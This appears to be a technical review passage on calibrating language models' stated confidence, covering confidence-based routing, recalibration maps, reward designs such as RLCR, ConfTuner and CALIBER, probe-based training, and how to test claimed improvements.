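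Suppose model A gets 90% of law questions and 60% of chemistry questions right, and model B does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, a router that sends each question to the model with the better record in that subject is right 90% of the time, against 75% for either model alone. Stated confidence could produce the same gain if each model reported higher confidence in its better subject, but the records already contain that information. To improve on the records, confidence would have to identify individual exceptions, such as the law questions that B gets right and A gets wrong.

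There seems to be no published comparison between sending each question to whichever untrained model states the highest confidence in advance and using a router trained on the same models' past results. Three experiments come close, but each differs from that test in an important way.

Zheng and colleagues report the most favourable result. They trained each Qwen model either to answer a question or to say "I don't know", which sent the question to the next larger model. They report that this balanced accuracy and cost better than existing routers did. But the method relies on models trained to refuse and doesn't compare stated confidences. Some of the existing routers were also weak. In the setting that valued accuracy most, the well-known router RouteLLM scored 0.41 on their combined measure of accuracy and cost, while picking a model at random scored 0.58.

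*MarketBench* (2026) is closer to routing by stated confidence, because models bid for tasks based on their own assessments. In simulated auctions over 93 tasks, the models earned an average of 8.5 cents per task, about 24 cents less than if they had known which tasks they could solve. Prompts designed to improve the models' self-knowledge improved their forecasts and changed which models won, but barely changed average profit. The study attributes the remaining shortfall mainly to weak self-assessment on individual tasks, where confidence would need to be more informative than a record of past results.

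In *Select-then-Solve* (2026), models chose between methods, such as answering directly or using tools, instead of between models. Their average accuracy was 48.4%, barely above the 47.6% from always answering directly. GPT-5 benefited from choosing, but Qwen3-30B fell to 27.5%, well below its accuracy without a choice. Each model relied heavily on one method, whereas a trained router varied its choices more with the task.

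A direct test would also need a third router that uses both past results and stated confidence. If it did no better than the router that uses past results alone, the stated confidence would be adding no useful information. The models would have to state their confidence without first solving the question, and the cost of asking all of them would count against the method. Until such a test is done, an operator who has graded answers from the intended task has better reason to choose models by those results than by their stated confidence.

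## Recalibrating and training stated confidence

An operator with graded answers can also use them to correct the model's stated confidence. The easiest method is recalibration, which adjusts the stated numbers without changing the model. The operator measures how often answers at each stated confidence were right, then replaces each stated value with that accuracy.

### Mapping stated confidence to observed accuracy

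Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states only three different confidences.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Confidence after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 85% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 5 | 25% |

On these questions, recalibration lowers the average confidence from 87% to 60%, the ECE from 0.27 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.281 to 0.193. The AUROC stays at 0.74 because the map is strictly increasing, which preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. The ten wrong answers that the model gave with 95% confidence still have the same confidence as the 40 right ones.

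Operators usually fit a curve instead when there are many confidence values and few answers at each. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits steps that never go down. Isotonic regression can map neighbouring confidence values to the same accuracy, and these ties can change the AUROC slightly.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted both maps to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to three other sets of factual questions.

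| Confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.825 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |

The maps nearly removed the calibration error on trivia, where the model got 73% of the questions right, but only halved it on the other questions, where it got 26% right. A map replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence on the questions used to fit it. If answers stated with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time on trivia and 40% on a new task, a map fitted on trivia would still turn 95% into 80%, which is 40 points too high for the new task. The operator therefore has to refit the map whenever the kind of question changes.

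### Rewarding accurate confidence

Better ranking requires a better signal, so developers also train models to state their confidence. They usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of *p* whatever confidence the model states, so this training does not favor any stated confidence over another.

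Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* as the stated confidence, the reward in their method, RLCR, is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

Its average value is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The remaining *p*² grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

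Other penalties can reward deliberate mistakes. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn the highest possible score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw even when combined with the reward for correctness. A guess that has a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence earns 0.

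Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that came with short passages. For each question, they had removed none, one or both of the passages needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
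| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and ranking, and the better ranking carried over almost fully to the other datasets. Calibration carried over less well, and an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the RLCR prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by just 0.03.

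Other groups got less favourable results when they tested RLCR against their own methods. In Wang, Zuo and colleagues' *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.562 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy there fell from 44.8% before training to 37.6% after. Changing the weight of the Brier penalty traded accuracy against calibration. The formula above contains no such conflict, but it describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. Fan, Gao and colleagues' *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR still used only a handful of confidence values and gave the same values to right and wrong answers. It proposed reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead.

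Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoided reinforcement learning. Their method uses the probability *s*ᵢ that the model gives to writing each whole number *i* from 0 to 100, and minimises

Σᵢ *s*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

Suppose an answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.579, and shifting all the probability to "20" lowers it to 0.04. The average loss over right and wrong outcomes is smallest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. This method needs only one graded answer per question, whereas some others sample many answers to estimate a target.

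When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on that dataset and from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA. On StrategyQA, which requires implicit reasoning steps, its ECE fell only from 0.147 to 0.139. They report AUROCs up to 14.4% higher than those of the best earlier method. When Xi and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Qwen3-14B on trivia, its AUROC on the three other sets of factual questions rose from 0.715 to 0.815, and its ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.125.

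ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number, so that number can contradict the chain of thought. In Xi and colleagues' test, about 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. In 28% of those, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training.

### Separate targets before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence twice in each response, before and after reasoning. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. The target for the second is 100% if that particular attempt succeeded and 0% if it failed. Training rewards correct answers and applies a separate Brier penalty to each confidence.

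They trained on mathematics and also tested on other subjects, including trivia. These scores are for the confidence stated after answering.

| Model size | Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Reward for correctness | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.674 |
| 7 billion | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.161 | 0.814 |
| 7 billion | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
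| 30 billion | Reward for correctness | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.509 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.144 | 0.808 |
| 30 billion | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.857 |

CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR in the smaller model, but the two were about equal on mathematics in the larger one. When the researchers swapped the targets to test whether the choice mattered, the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.111 to 0.256, while its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.840. Matching each confidence to its target seems to help calibration on new subjects more than it helps ranking.

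These scores don't show whether the in-advance confidence, which a router would need, improved as much. It was also harder to train. When the researchers trained everything together, the in-advance confidence soon collapsed to a few values, because its target was the same for every attempt at a problem and gave only a weak training signal. They solved this by training it alone first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

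### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Probes often separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, so they can supply training targets. In future confidence distillation, Kale first trained a probe on activations recorded after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from activations recorded before the answer. The second predictor recovered much of the calibration gained by answering and transferred between datasets in the same domain. But the method does not change what the model says, so it works only where the operator can read activations.

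Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's scores as its confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question from a reasoning model, and a probe scored each response from the model's activations just before the final answer. Software replaced every confidence stated in the response with that score. Another model then rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the score, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. The researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model's base version on 10,000 of the edited responses. In other runs they used different labels. The results for Qwen3-14B are below.

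| Confidence in the training responses | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own, unchanged | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

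The share of right answers was a closer estimate of the model's accuracy on a training question than the probe's score, but a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's scores from its own activations, but has to memorise the remaining variation in accuracy question by question.

A further experiment separated the order of the labels from their values and found that order mattered far more on new questions. Combining the probe's order with the other labels' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other question sets. Combining the other labels' order with the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than the 0.227 in the table.

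Training on one average score per question worked at least as well as training on a separate score for each response. This suggests that the model mainly learned which questions it tends to get right. The probe was weak at picking out the right answer among several to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

The most detailed study of what such training teaches is *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026). They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a chain of thought. Each prediction came from a probe trained together with small changes to the model's weights, so the models did not state their confidence in writing.

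The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They defined consistency as

1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not that option is right. These are the values for three made-up cases with four options.

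| Case | Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| Has a misconception | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Misconceptions show whether a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy or its consistency, because they lead the model to give answers that are consistent but wrong. If confidence follows accuracy, plotting confidence against accuracy gives a straight line. If it follows consistency, the plot is U-shaped, because confidence is high both where the model is reliably right and where it is reliably wrong.

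Yax and colleagues tested the models on topics they had left out of training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the plot for medical questions was U-shaped. The model's confidence on these questions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

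To compare all ten models, the researchers subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency. The difference averaged −0.12 on academic and medical questions and 0.27 in arithmetic.

The difference could have come from arithmetic or from how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, and the training included harder multiplications and additions as easy as the test questions. The medical test covered whole fields missing from the training, such as ophthalmology. To separate these explanations, the researchers tested every trained model on every dataset.

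| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All datasets | −0.13 |

In models trained on other subjects, confidence followed consistency on arithmetic questions too, so the subject alone did not make confidence follow accuracy. Similarity to the training data mattered more. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

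Early in training on academic and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency, even on the training questions. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The models had largely learned how accurate they were on particular questions.

The probe originally read the end of the network, where consistency is easy to detect because the model computes its answer probabilities there. To address this concern, the researchers moved the probe to the middle and trained everything again. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, but the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic almost disappeared, falling to 0.02.

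These results don't prove that the models calculate their own consistency. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one option on each of 100 questions, and that option is correct on 80 of them. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the 20 mistakes, the best it can do is state 80% confidence on all 100, which would be calibrated. Confidence would still be high both on questions the model almost always gets wrong and on those it almost always gets right. The U shape could reflect this missing information rather than a particular mechanism. In either case, confidence can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

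Xi and colleagues found the same weakness in models that reason before answering. They asked each multiple-choice question with its options in four different orders. When a model chose the same wrong answer every time, its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method. The probe's average was 0.67, so training a model to state the probe's score can't fix this either.

Yax and colleagues liken a model learning how accurate it is on questions similar to its training data to an outside observer learning the model's track record. Consistency is a property of the model's own answers, so it could in principle provide a signal specific to that model. But the study didn't test whether one model's trained confidence also predicts another model's consistency, as it might if models are uncertain about the same questions.

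### A failed experiment and its rescue

Training can also fail because of the examples it uses. Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, which had stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers.

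The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment stopped under its registered rules. Cacioli blames the filter, which had removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could fit the training data by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, but it was 0.501 in a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions. The improvement therefore required the correct pairing of targets and questions, not just practice with the format.

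The rescued model was still poorly calibrated. It wrote "5%" or "95%" on almost every question. Answers marked "5%" were right 22.3% of the time and those marked "95%" were right 77.1% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. With only two values, an operator can't choose how many answers to withhold. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy.

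On MMLU, a benchmark absent from the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the gain is hard to interpret because the style of the replies had changed and Cacioli had to grade each version with different software. The revised experiment shows that a small model can learn a useful two-way signal for familiar kinds of questions, but it covers only one model and one training run, and the revision was made after the planned experiment had failed.

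### How to judge a claimed improvement

A convincing test uses new subjects as well as new questions. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers held out a whole category, but it was so close to the training data that confidence still followed accuracy. Some of the new subjects should be ones the model usually gets wrong. The smaller CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics but 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got 5% right.

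The trained model should also have a higher AUROC than a recalibrated version of the original, since recalibration alone can produce a low ECE on familiar questions. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, one method gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 on mathematics, about what it would get by stating its average accuracy for every question. The comparison should also include accuracy, because training can change the model's answers as well as its stated confidence.

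A tester can look for consistent errors by asking each question ten times and picking out those on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If the model's average stated confidence is as high on those questions as on the ones it always gets right, training hasn't taught it to state lower confidence when it is consistently wrong.

If stated confidence will be used for routing or vote weighting, the test also needs questions on which the models disagree. A model that learns to recognise hard questions can improve its ECE and AUROC without its confidence becoming any more useful for comparing it with other models. The tester can train two models in the same way, take the questions that only one of them gets right, and count how often that model is the more confident. Chance would give 50%. With 200 such questions the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 53%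 would be no evidence of a self-specific signal.
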